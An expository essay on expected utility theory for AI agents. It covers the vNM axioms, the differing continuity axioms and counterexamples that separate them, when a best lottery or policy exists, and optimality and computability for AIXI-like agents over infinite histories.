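# Continuity and concavity in the utility functions of AI agents, and what can be optimised under each

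## Preferences over mixtures of outcomes

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose between options whose results are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, when they proved that an agent ranks its options by expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy a few conditions, now known as the vNM axioms. The theory has since spread from economics to artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the expected sum of reward serves as the expected utility.

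Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it faces four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Most of these are challenges to a particular axiom. Infinite value is a problem for continuity, which is roughly the condition that small changes in probability never abruptly change a ranking. Some forms of risk aversion are a problem for independence, the condition that allows a gamble's value to be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. An agent that violates independence may value gambles in a way that is concave in the probabilities, and may then prefer a gamble to any of its prizes.

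### Lotteries and mixtures

A delivery robot's run can end in three ways: the parcel arrives on time, arrives late, or gets lost. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes like these. With probabilities listed in that order, A = (0.7, 0.3, 0) is a lottery with a 70% chance of an on-time parcel and no chance of a lost one, while B = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a 50% chance of a lost parcel. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome.

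A mixture pA + (1−p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Li (2025) works through an example in *From Axioms to Algorithms* with p = 0.6. The first outcome has probability 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B, so its probability under the mixture is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Calculating the other two probabilities the same way gives the mixture M = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The three probabilities add up to 1, so any two determine the third, and each lottery can be drawn as a point on a plane. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* put the probability of the middle outcome on the horizontal axis and that of the best outcome on the vertical axis. The lotteries then fill a triangle with a sure outcome at each corner.

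```
chance of "on time"
1.0  on time
0.9  | .
0.8  |   .
0.7  |     A
0.6  |       .
0.5  |     M   .
0.4  |           .
0.3  |             .
0.2  |     B         .
0.1  |                 .
0.0  lost - - - - - - -  late
                chance of "late"
```

M lies three-fifths of the way along the straight segment from B to A. In general, the mixtures of two lotteries are exactly the points on the segment between them.

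The drawing relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent cares only about final outcomes and can multiply out the odds of a gamble in several stages, so that a coin toss followed by a lottery is equivalent to a single lottery with the same final odds. The second is that the agent knows the probabilities, which is realistic in few settings other than casinos. However, Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent that has to form its own beliefs also maximises expected utility, under assumptions that Wolitzky's *Expected Utility Theory* describes as roughly similar.

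### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when it finds A strictly better, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the vNM axioms in this form, for all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
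- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some p between 0 and 1 (ends included) with pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

Completeness allows an agent to like two options equally, but not to have no view about how they compare. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose a weighted coin gives the robot C if it lands tails and its choice of A or B if it lands heads. Under the independence axiom, only the heads branch should settle the choice, because the tails branch is the same either way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since the common part C drops out of both sides. MIT OpenCourseWare interprets the axiom as "dynamic consistency", meaning that an agent that planned to take A if the coin landed heads still wants A after it does.

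The continuity axiom in the list is called solvability because the agent can always solve for a break-even point. If the robot prefers a late parcel to a lost one and an on-time parcel to a late one, then some gamble between an on-time parcel and a lost one is exactly as good to it as a late parcel. Solvability stands in here for several continuity axioms, which are not equivalent when independence fails.

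### The theorem, and why value is linear in the probabilities

For a finite set of outcomes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, one number u(x) for each outcome x, such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σ A(x)u(x) ≥ Σ B(x)u(x),

where A(x) is the probability of x under A. Any other utility function that does the job has the form au + b, with a positive.

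Expected-utility preferences satisfy the axioms, as is easy to check. The proof of the converse in MIT OpenCourseWare shows what each axiom contributes. By completeness and transitivity, there is a best and a worst outcome, and by independence every lottery lies between them. If the two are equally good, the agent is indifferent to everything and u = 0 represents its preferences. Otherwise, by continuity, each lottery A is exactly as good as some mixture of the two, and V(A) is the weight on the best outcome in that mixture. By independence, more weight on the best outcome is strictly better, so V(A) is unique and ranks the lotteries correctly.

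It remains to value a mixture pA + (1−p)B. Independence lets the agent swap A and B for their best-and-worst equivalents without a change in value. What comes out is again a mixture of best and worst, with weight pV(A) + (1−p)V(B) on the best. So

V(pA + (1−p)B) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(B).

Continuity lets us assign each mixture a number V that represents the agent's preferences, and independence makes V linear in the probabilities. The utility u(x) is V applied to the sure outcome x.

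Suppose the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and a lottery with a 40% chance of on time and a 60% chance of lost. Its utilities are then 1 for on time, 0.4 for late and 0 for lost. Lottery A is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, B is worth 0.32, and M is worth 0.62, which equals 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.32. In the triangle, lotteries of equal value form parallel straight lines, whose slope is determined by the number 0.4. One of these lines runs from the "late" corner to the point 0.4 of the way up the left edge. According to *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), the interesting part of the theorem is that one number per outcome encodes preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

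The scale and zero point of u are arbitrary, but its curvature is not. If we replace the robot's utilities with their square roots, they become 1, about 0.63 and 0. The order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the robot's preferences over gambles change. It used to prefer an even gamble between on time and lost (0.5) to a sure late parcel (0.4), and now it prefers the late parcel. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* warns against confusing u with another function that economists call "utility", which only orders sure things and can be replaced by any increasing transformation of itself. The vNM function describes how an agent trades one gamble against another, and it need not measure how much the agent enjoys anything.

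Because expected utility is linear in probabilities, a mixture is never better than its best part. For example, a weighted average of 0.82 and 0.32 cannot exceed 0.82. An expected-utility maximiser may toss a coin between two equally good options, but it gains nothing by doing so. This result follows from independence and does not require continuity. If A ≽ B, independence preserves that ranking when each is mixed with A in the same proportion. Mixing A with A gives A, so A ≽ pA + (1−p)B. An agent that strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts therefore violates independence.

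### Concave in money, concave in the probabilities

A function is concave when its value at an average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points, so its graph bends downward or stays straight. Writers on decision theory apply the word to two different functions, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion.

An agent is risk averse if it always likes getting a gamble's expected amount of money, or of any other resource, for sure at least as much as the gamble itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* derives the result that an expected-utility maximiser is risk averse exactly when its utility of wealth is concave. Suppose an agent with utility u(x) = √x is offered a fair coin flip between 0 and 100 dollars. The flip has expected utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, which is the utility of 25 dollars. So the agent would swap the flip for any sure sum above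 25 dollars, although the flip pays 50 on average.

These preferences are consistent with the axioms. If the chance of the 100 dollars is p, the gamble's expected utility is 10p, which is linear in p even though utility is not linear in money. An agent that maximises expected utility can also appear to penalise variance. If its utility from wealth x is −e^(−αx), where α is a positive constant, and its wealth is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then the gamble is as good to it as a certain wealth of μ − ασ²/2. The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses this sort of utility function, which maps the quantity of resources under the agent's control to how good an outcome the agent could reach with them.

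The other function is the valuation, which gives a number to each whole lottery. It is concave in the probabilities when

V(pA + (1−p)B) ≥ pV(A) + (1−p)V(B),

so that a mixture rates at least as high as the weighted average of its parts. This is the subject of Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*. Expected utility meets the condition with equality, but other valuations can put a mixture above both of its parts. Wolitzky imagines a restaurant that will not sell steak or chicken, only lotteries between them, and a diner who picks whichever lottery has a chance of steak closest to one half.

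An agent can have sensible reasons to prefer a lottery to any of its outcomes. Suppose a host must order one dish for two guests, one of whom eats only steak and the other only chicken, and rates each lottery by the worse-off guest's chance of dinner. If s is the chance of steak, the lottery's value is the smaller of s and 1−s. Sure steak and sure chicken each score 0, and a coin flip scores ½.

Wolitzky's check of independence also applies to the host, who prefers the coin flip to sure chicken. Mixing each option half and half with sure steak turns the coin flip into a ¾ chance of steak, which scores ¼, and the chicken into a ½ chance of steak, which scores ½. The host's preference reverses even though both options were mixed with the same thing, which violates independence. The other axioms hold. The host's preferences are complete and transitive because a numerical score represents them,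 and solvable because that score changes continuously with the odds.

The shape of a valuation depends partly on the scale used to write it. The square root of the robot's expected utility is concave in the probabilities rather than linear, but it ranks all lotteries in the same order, so the robot still satisfies independence. By contrast, an agent that strictly prefers the flip to either prize violates expected utility on any scale.

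### From lotteries to policies

An AI agent usually makes a series of choices, seeing the result of each before making the next, rather than choosing a single lottery. The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

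A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state or after each history, where a history is the full record of a run so far. Bowling and colleagues explain that a policy and an environment together fix a probability distribution over histories, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery whose outcomes are whole histories. If the agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, each history can be given a utility. Breaking that utility into rewards that depend only on the latest step requires a further axiom.

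The return is the total reward collected in one run, usually discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value function gives the expected return from following the policy starting in each state.

The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the best achievable value of a state, v(s), to the values of the states that can come next:

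v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Suppose the robot is at its depot with γ = 0.9. It can call a van, which is certain to deliver, for a reward of 0.9. Or it can ride out itself, with an 80% chance of a delivery worth 1 and a 20% chance of returning to the depot to choose again. The equation is then v = max(0.9, 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × v). Riding out every time gives v = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976, so the robot should ride. Comparing two numbers at one state is enough to find the best plan for a run of any length.

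The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected share of discounted time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

For the robot that always rides, d(depot, ride) is 0.1/0.82, or about 0.122. The rest of the time falls after delivery, when nothing more happens. The expected return is Σ d(s, a)r(s, a)/(1−γ), which is 0.122 × 0.8/0.1, or 0.976 again. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, just as expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

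Both calculations depend on the axioms. Independence allows the robot to use the Bellman equation to decide at the depot without considering the branches on which the parcel has already arrived. The host with two guests could not always plan this way, because the best choice on one branch may depend on what the others offer. Continuity affects whether a best lottery exists. If an agent's valuation rose with the chance of an on-time parcel but collapsed when that chance reached 1, any lottery with a chance below 1 would be worse than one with a slightly higher chance, so no lottery would be best. Which assumptions on the ranking ensure that a best policy exists, and which make it computable?

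## The different continuity axioms and what each guarantees

Decision theorists use the word "continuity" for several conditions, and only some of them ensure that a best lottery exists. The common versions are equivalent for an agent that satisfies independence, so the differences rarely matter in textbooks, but they matter for an agent that violates independence, such as the host with two guests.

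### Four versions of the axiom

For all lotteries A, B and C:

- Solvability: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p in [0, 1].
- Archimedean axiom: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
- Mixture continuity: the sets {p : pA + (1−p)B ≽ C} and {p : C ≽ pA + (1−p)B} are closed.
- Topological continuity: if Aₙ → A, Bₙ → B, and Aₙ ≽ Bₙ for every n, then A ≽ B.

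The Archimedean axiom is named after the principle that no length is infinitely longer than another. Applied to preferences, it means that no lottery is infinitely worse than another. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C as long as the chance of C is small enough, even if C is a disaster.

A set of numbers is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. So if mixtures with weights 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on are all at least as good as C, mixture continuity requires the mixture with weight 0.3 to be at least as good as C too. Topological continuity requires the same for every convergent sequence of lotteries, including those that approach their limit along a curve. It therefore needs a definition of convergence for lotteries. With finitely many outcomes, Aₙ → A means that the probability of each outcome under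 Aₙ converges to its probability under A.

Bowling and colleagues use solvability, as does the section *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Solvability is also the usual axiom in mathematical psychology. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) quotes the decision theorists Köbberling and Wakker, who argued that solvability is the main empirical content of continuity and that assuming it directly is more natural. According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern used the Archimedean axiom.

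Israel Herstein and John Milnor introduced mixture continuity in a 1953 paper. According to *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), they wanted to prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without defining distance or convergence between lotteries. Their axiom refers only to convergence of the mixing weight, which is a number. Topological continuity is the standard assumption in the theory of markets. Gérard Debreu used it in 1954 to show when a numerical function can represent a consumer's preferences.

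### Why they agree under independence

Suppose preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, and that A ≻ B ≻ C. Let M(p) = pA + (1−p)C, the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. By independence, M(p) gets strictly better as p rises, so there is a switching point p\* below which B is better than M(p) and above which B is worse.

The textbook's proof finds p\* by repeated halving, which requires no continuity axiom. The agent compares B with M(½), then with M(¼) or M(¾) depending on the answer, and so on. Ten comparisons locate p\* to within 1/1024.

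Continuity adds a tie between M(p\*) and B. Solvability requires a tie at some weight, and p\* is the only weight where one is still possible. Since M(0) is worse than B and M(1) is better, the tie means that p\* lies strictly between 0 and 1. Weights on either side of p\* therefore satisfy the Archimedean axiom. The weights at which M(p) is at least as good as B run from p\* to 1, including p\*, so they form a closed set, as mixture continuity requires.

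The reverse implications also hold. Suppose the Archimedean axiom holds but M(p\*) is strictly better than B. Then M(p\*) ≻ B ≻ C, so some mixture of M(p\*) and C is still better than B. This is impossible because the mixture puts a weight below p\* on A, and B is better than all such mixtures. A similar argument with A in place of C shows that M(p\*) can't be worse than B, so M(p\*) and B are tied.

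Under mixture continuity, the set of weights p at which M(p) is at least as good as B is closed, and so is the set at which M(p) is at most as good as B. Preferences are complete, so every weight from 0 to 1 is in at least one of these sets. Neither set is empty, and an interval can't be divided into two non-empty closed sets that don't overlap, so some weight is in both. At that weight, M(p) is exactly as good as B.

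Any of these three axioms can serve as the continuity axiom in the vNM theorem. Topological continuity also holds when there are finitely many outcomes, because expected utility varies continuously with the probabilities. With infinitely many outcomes, it is a stronger assumption and can force utility to be bounded.

The theorem's proof relies on this tie to measure utility. When A is the best outcome and C the worst, u(B) is the switching point p\*.

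Without the tie we could still compute p\*, but it would not always represent the agent's preferences. A delivery robot might accept no risk of losing a parcel, and care about punctuality only when the risk of loss is equal. It would prefer a late parcel to every gamble between on time and lost, even one with a 99.999% chance of on time. The switching point p\* for a late parcel is therefore 1, the same as for an on-time parcel, although the robot strictly prefers the parcel on time. The robot's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but no single utility function can represent them because they rank avoiding loss strictly above punctuality.

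Small changes in the wording of a continuity axiom can matter. The May 2025 version of Li's proof uses an Archimedean-style axiom that assumes only A ≽ B ≽ C and A ≻ C, so B can be A itself. In that case, the axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be strictly better than A, but independence makes every such mixture strictly worse. As printed, Li's axioms can therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but this check only covers whether the theorem follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms describe the intended agent.

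### How they come apart without independence

For complete and transitive preferences, some of the implications still hold. Topological continuity implies mixture continuity, because lotteries converge whenever the mixing weights do. Mixture continuity implies solvability, because the argument from two closed sets did not use independence. It also implies the Archimedean axiom, because the weights at which M(p) is at most as good as B form a closed set that excludes 1, and therefore excludes all weights close enough to 1. None of these implications can be reversed.

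Alex Mennen found a simple ranking that satisfies solvability but not mixture continuity. In it, all lotteries are equally good except one sure outcome, which is worse than the rest. A robot with these preferences would dislike losing the parcel for certain but be indifferent between all other lotteries, including a guaranteed on-time delivery and a one-in-a-million chance of it. Mennen was answering a question from the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had come to reject independence and wanted axioms that would make an agent's valuation concave.

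Solvability holds trivially because there are only two levels of preference. If A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ties with A or with C, so a mixture of A and C with weight 1 or 0 on A is as good as B. The Archimedean axiom also holds, because it only applies when three lotteries are at three different levels. But mixture continuity fails. A mixture of a lost parcel, with weight p, and a late one is as good as a late parcel for every p below 1 and worse at p = 1. The set of weights at which the mixture is at least as good as a late parcel is therefore [0, 1), which is not closed.

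Solvability and the Archimedean axiom do not guarantee mixture continuity, even when preferences have infinitely many levels. The following example adapts one from Ghosh and colleagues to lotteries with two outcomes. Let t be the chance of the first outcome, and give each lottery the value sin(1/t), or 1 if t = 0. As t approaches 0, the value swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster. Any segment that reaches t = 0 therefore contains lotteries of every value from −1 to 1, so solvability and the Archimedean axiom both hold. The lotteries with t = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on all have value 0, but they converge to a lottery with value 1. A lottery with value ½ is better than every member of the sequence but worse than its limit, which violates mixture continuity.

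Solvability and the Archimedean axiom do not imply each other either. Suppose an agent values a certain win at 2, a certain loss at 0, and every gamble between them at 1. Solvability holds, because any gamble ties with any other. The Archimedean axiom fails, because no gamble between a win and a loss is strictly better than another. Now suppose an agent values a chance t of winning at t if t is rational, and at 0 otherwise. The Archimedean axiom holds, because whenever A ≻ B ≻ C, some rational chance near A's is better than B and any irrational chance between A's and C's is worse. Solvability fails when A is a certain win, B is an even chance of winning, and C is an irrational chance just above 0.9. Every mixture of A and C is then worth either 0 or more than 0.9, so none ties with B, which is worth 0.5.

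Each of these rankings can be written as a numerical function, but Garrabrant found a ranking that satisfies solvability and can't be written as one. The example again has two outcomes, and t is the chance of the first. Two lotteries tie whenever their values of t differ by a rational number, so 0.2 ties with 0.7 but not with 1/√2. This sorts the lotteries into uncountably many classes, and every segment, however short, contains members of all of them. The classes are then ranked by a well-order, an ordering in which every non-empty collection has a lowest member. The axiom of choice guarantees that such an ordering exists but doesn't show how to construct one.

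The segment between A and C contains infinitely many members of B's class, and each is a mixture of A and C that ties with B. The segment also contains members of A's class and of C's, so the Archimedean axiom holds too.

But no real-valued function can represent this ranking. In a well-order, every class except a top one has an immediate successor, so the function would have to leave a gap between each class's number and the next. These gaps don't overlap, and each contains a rational number. Since there are uncountably many classes, there would have to be uncountably many rational numbers, but there are only countably many. If we choose a well-order with no top class, there is also no best lottery, because for every lottery the agent likes another one better.

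### When a best lottery exists

No computer could encounter Garrabrant's example directly. One that stores probabilities as fractions could only represent lotteries from a single class, all of which tie. But a best lottery can also fail to exist when preferences have a simple formula. If we change the ranking based on sin(1/t) so that a lottery's value is (1−t) sin(1/t), with value 0 at t = 0, solvability and the Archimedean axiom still hold. The peaks are now about 0.87 at t ≈ 0.127, 0.93 at t ≈ 0.071 and 0.95 at t ≈ 0.049. They approach 1 as t approaches 0, but no lottery has value 1.

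Mixture continuity guarantees that every segment of lotteries contains a best one. For each lottery B on the segment, mixture continuity implies that the set of lotteries on the segment at least as good as B is closed. Any finite number of these sets have a lottery in common, namely the best of the lotteries B that define them. Since the segment is compact and the sets are closed, all of them together have a lottery in common, and it is at least as good as every lottery on the segment.

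The condition is sufficient for a best lottery to exist but not necessary, since Mennen's ranking violates it and has many best lotteries. The proof uses only half of mixture continuity, which is that a limit of lotteries that are each at least as good as B is also at least as good as B, so an agent whose valuation jumps up at a limit can still have a best lottery.

With three or more outcomes, mixture continuity is no longer enough. Let x and y be the chances of the first two outcomes, and let the third outcome take up the remaining probability. Give each lottery the value

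V(x, y) = (1−y) · 2xy² / (x² + y⁴),

and give the third outcome for certain, where x = y = 0, the value 0. The fraction is a function that Angelo Genocchi and Giuseppe Peano published in 1884, and Uyanik and Khan use it to show that mixture continuity is weaker than topological continuity. It is continuous along every straight line. On the curve x = y², however, it equals 1, so V = 1−y. The lottery with y = 0.1 and x = 0.01 is worth 0.9, and the one with y = 0.01 and x = 0.0001 is worth 0.99. The values approach 1 as the lotteries approach the sure third outcome, which is worth 0. Since V never reaches 1, there is no best lottery, even though every segment has one.

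Topological continuity restores the guarantee that a best lottery exists. The set of all lotteries over finitely many outcomes is compact, as a segment is. So if the lotteries at least as good as B form a closed set for every B, the proof for a segment also works for the whole set.

Another way to restore it is to assume that the agent doesn't dislike mixing. Economists call preferences convex if, whenever A and B are each at least as good as C, every mixture of A and B is too. The host with two guests has convex preferences, as does any expected-utility maximiser. For complete, transitive and convex preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes, Uyanik and Khan prove that mixture continuity and topological continuity are equivalent. Both are also equivalent to solvability combined with a density condition, which requires that if A ≻ B, some lottery is worse than A and better than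 B.

To see why density helps, suppose that along some segment every lottery before the endpoint D is at least as good as C, but D is worse than C. By density, there is a lottery E with C ≻ E ≻ D. By solvability, some lottery before D must be exactly as good as E. But every lottery before D is at least as good as C, and therefore better than E, which is a contradiction. A failure of closure always has this form, because convexity ensures that the lotteries at least as good as C occupy one unbroken stretch of the segment.

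Garrabrant proposed the density condition to exclude Mennen's example, but wasn't sure it would suffice. Uyanik and Khan's theorem implies that the condition suffices for convex preferences. They also show that a stronger Archimedean axiom works, which says that if A ≻ B, then for any lottery D, some mixture of A and D is better than B, and A is better than some mixture of B and D. Mennen's robot violates this axiom because a certain loss becomes as good as everything else when any chance of another outcome is added. Sam Eisenstat proved that solvability and convexity are enough if we only need a best lottery to exist.

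Instead of convexity, economists can often assume monotonicity, which means that having more of every good is never worse. Ghosh and colleagues show that monotonicity and density together also make the continuity axioms equivalent in the interior of a suitable space of goods. The result does not carry over to lotteries, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising one means lowering another.

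### Continuity and completeness

Continuity is easy to treat as a technical convenience, because no finite list of choices could ever refute it. However, continuity axioms can have large consequences when combined. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, studied preferences that may leave some lotteries uncompared. He assumed finitely many outcomes, transitivity, independence, and at least one strict preference. He also assumed reflexivity, which means that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Under these assumptions, any two of the following conditions imply the third:

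- Completeness.
- Mixture continuity, in the form that {p : pA + (1−p)B ≽ C} is closed for all A, B and C.
- The stronger Archimedean axiom, in the form that if A ≻ B, then for every D there is some p strictly between 0 and 1 with pA + (1−p)D ≻ B.

Dubra's 2010 working paper credits Robert Aumann with observing that the two continuity axioms are equivalent for complete preferences. Dubra himself showed that the two axioms together imply completeness.

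An agent with incomplete preferences can satisfy mixture continuity but violate the Archimedean axiom. One example is a robot that judges lotteries by their expected scores for speed and safety, and finds A at least as good as B if and only if A scores at least as high on both. Let A score 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and let B score 0.5 on both, so that A ≻ B. Now suppose A is mixed with a lottery D that scores 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety. However small the weight on D, the mixture is faster but less safe than B, so the robot can't compare them.

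We could make the robot satisfy the Archimedean axiom by having it prefer one option to another only when the first scores strictly higher on both criteria, and be indifferent only when both scores are equal. But then mixture continuity would fail instead. Suppose we mix A with a lottery that scores 0.6 on both criteria. Any mixture that includes some chance of that lottery scores higher than B on both criteria, so the robot prefers it to B. As that chance shrinks to zero, the mixture approaches A, which the robot can't compare with B because A is only as safe as B.

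Dubra's proof first shows that, with independence, mixture continuity implies that two sets are closed: the lotteries at least as good as a given lottery B, and those at most as good as B. The Archimedean axiom implies that the sets of lotteries strictly better and strictly worse than B are open, meaning that each member can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Completeness then follows from a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler.

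Suppose A ≻ B, and consider the set of lotteries that are better than B or worse than A. This set is open. It is also closed, because including the lotteries that tie with B or with A adds nothing, since a lottery that ties with B is already worse than A, and one that ties with A is already better than B. The space of lotteries is connected, so a non-empty set that is both open and closed must be the whole space. Every lottery is therefore better than B or worse than A.

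Now suppose the agent can't compare D and E, and that D is better than B. (If D is instead worse than A, the argument is the same with the directions reversed.) Applying the previous result to D ≻ B shows that E is better than B or worse than D. E can't be worse than D, since the agent can't compare them, so E is better than B. The set of lotteries worse than both D and E therefore contains B. This set is open. It is also closed, because a lottery that tied with one of D and E and was no better than the other would let the agent compare D and E. The set must then contain every lottery, including D, which is impossible because D isn't worse than itself.

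McCarthy and Mikkola (2018) extend Dubra's result to infinitely many dimensions, with a slightly stronger Archimedean axiom. Completeness doesn't require independence either. In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) drop independence and weaken transitivity, assuming only that indifference is transitive and that two lotteries that tie are better and worse than the same things. If at least one strict preference exists, mixture continuity and the Archimedean axiom then imply both completeness and full transitivity. An agent that satisfies these weak consistency conditions but leaves some lotteries uncompared must therefore violate one of the two continuity axioms.

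## Infinite histories and unbounded utility

Topological continuity guarantees a best lottery when there are finitely many outcomes. An agent that runs indefinitely has infinitely many, because each outcome is an endless history of actions and percepts (what the agent observes at each step, including any reward). Such an agent can satisfy all four vNM axioms and still have no best policy.

### Continuity over histories

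A utility function on infinite histories is continuous if two histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utility. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have utilities within ε of each other.

Discounted reward meets this condition. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first H steps adds at most 10 × 0.9^H to the return, which is less than 0.01 when H = 66. A utility function that assigns 1 to a history if the robot ever delivers its parcel and 0 otherwise does not meet the condition. Two histories can be identical for a million steps without a delivery and still differ in utility by 1, because only one contains a later delivery.

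Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a problem in which an agent can act or wait at each step, and only its first act earns a reward. Acting first at step t gives a reward of 1−1/t, with no discounting, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before acting always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal for an expected-utility maximiser, even if it can randomise.

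The agent satisfies the vNM axioms, because it ranks policies by expected utility. The problem is that its utility function is discontinuous at the history in which it never acts. As the agent's first action moves from step 10 to 100 to 1,000 and beyond, the resulting history matches that one for longer and its utility approaches 1, but the utility of never acting is 0.

Multiplying the reward by 0.9^t removes the jump, because acting very late is then worth almost as little as never acting. The best policy is to act at step 4, which gives the agent 0.492. Acting at step 2 gives 0.405, step 3 gives 0.486, step 5 gives 0.472, and every later step gives less.

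### When a best policy exists

Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists whenever utility is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts. Their argument combines continuity with compactness.

An optimal deterministic policy can be constructed from a sequence of deterministic policies whose expected utilities approach the highest achievable level. Infinitely many policies in the sequence share a first action, because there are only finitely many actions. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after every possible first percept, and so on for each later step. These shared choices define a limit policy, which agrees with members of the sequence for as many steps as we like. Two policies that agree for H steps give the same probabilities to the first H steps of the history, so by continuity their expected utilities differ by at most ε if H is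 large enough. The limit policy therefore reaches the highest level, and randomised policies can't beat it.

Upper semicontinuity is enough for this result. It requires that when histories converge, the utility of the limit is at least as high as the level their utilities approach, so utility may jump up at a limit but not down. Suppose a history is worth 1 if the robot never loses a parcel and 0 otherwise. Histories with a first loss at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are all worth 0, but they converge to a history with no loss, which is worth 1. This utility function isn't continuous, but it is upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists.

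Even without a best policy, an agent with bounded utility can get as close as it likes to the highest achievable level. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, acting at step 100 comes within 0.01 of it. A near-optimal policy is also often the most an agent could compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. AIXI has an optimal policy if rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, but no program can settle on that policy's actions, even if it can keep revising its answers forever. One reason is that finding the best action can require knowing whether two actions have exactly the same value. Leike and Hutter show that such a program can settle on the actions of a version of AIXI that only needs to come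 within ε of the optimum.

The reply works for an agent that can commit to a plan. An agent that reconsiders at every step may still wait forever, because at step 100 the plan to act at step 101 is also within 0.01 of the highest level and slightly better than acting now. If the agent waits forever, it ends up with 0, the worst possible result.

### Histories that break off

AIXI's beliefs create a further difficulty for general utility functions. Some of its hypotheses are programs that predict a finite number of percepts and then produce nothing, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI gives to the continuations of a history can therefore add up to less than the probability of the history itself. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death, in which case the utility function must also be defined for finite histories.

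Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They value a policy by a Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility over all ways of assigning the missing probability to continuations. Suppose a policy gives the robot a 0.5 chance of a history worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of one worth 0.4. The missing 0.2 could go to continuations worth anything from 0 to 1. Expected utility is lowest when it all goes to continuations worth 0, so the policy's value is 0.5 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.62.

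Unlike the host with two guests, this worst-case rule doesn't violate independence, because it is equivalent to giving each broken-off history the utility of its worst continuation and then taking an ordinary expectation. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the result is AIXI's usual value function.

Under the worst-case valuation, a program can approximate the optimal value from below if utility is non-negative and continuous, and if a program can approximate both the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example if rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter add that their result does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's approximation of AIXI, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

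### Which objectives an agent can learn

A best policy may exist even if the agent has no reliable way to find it. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) examines which objectives such an agent can learn, where an objective is any bounded function that scores infinite histories.

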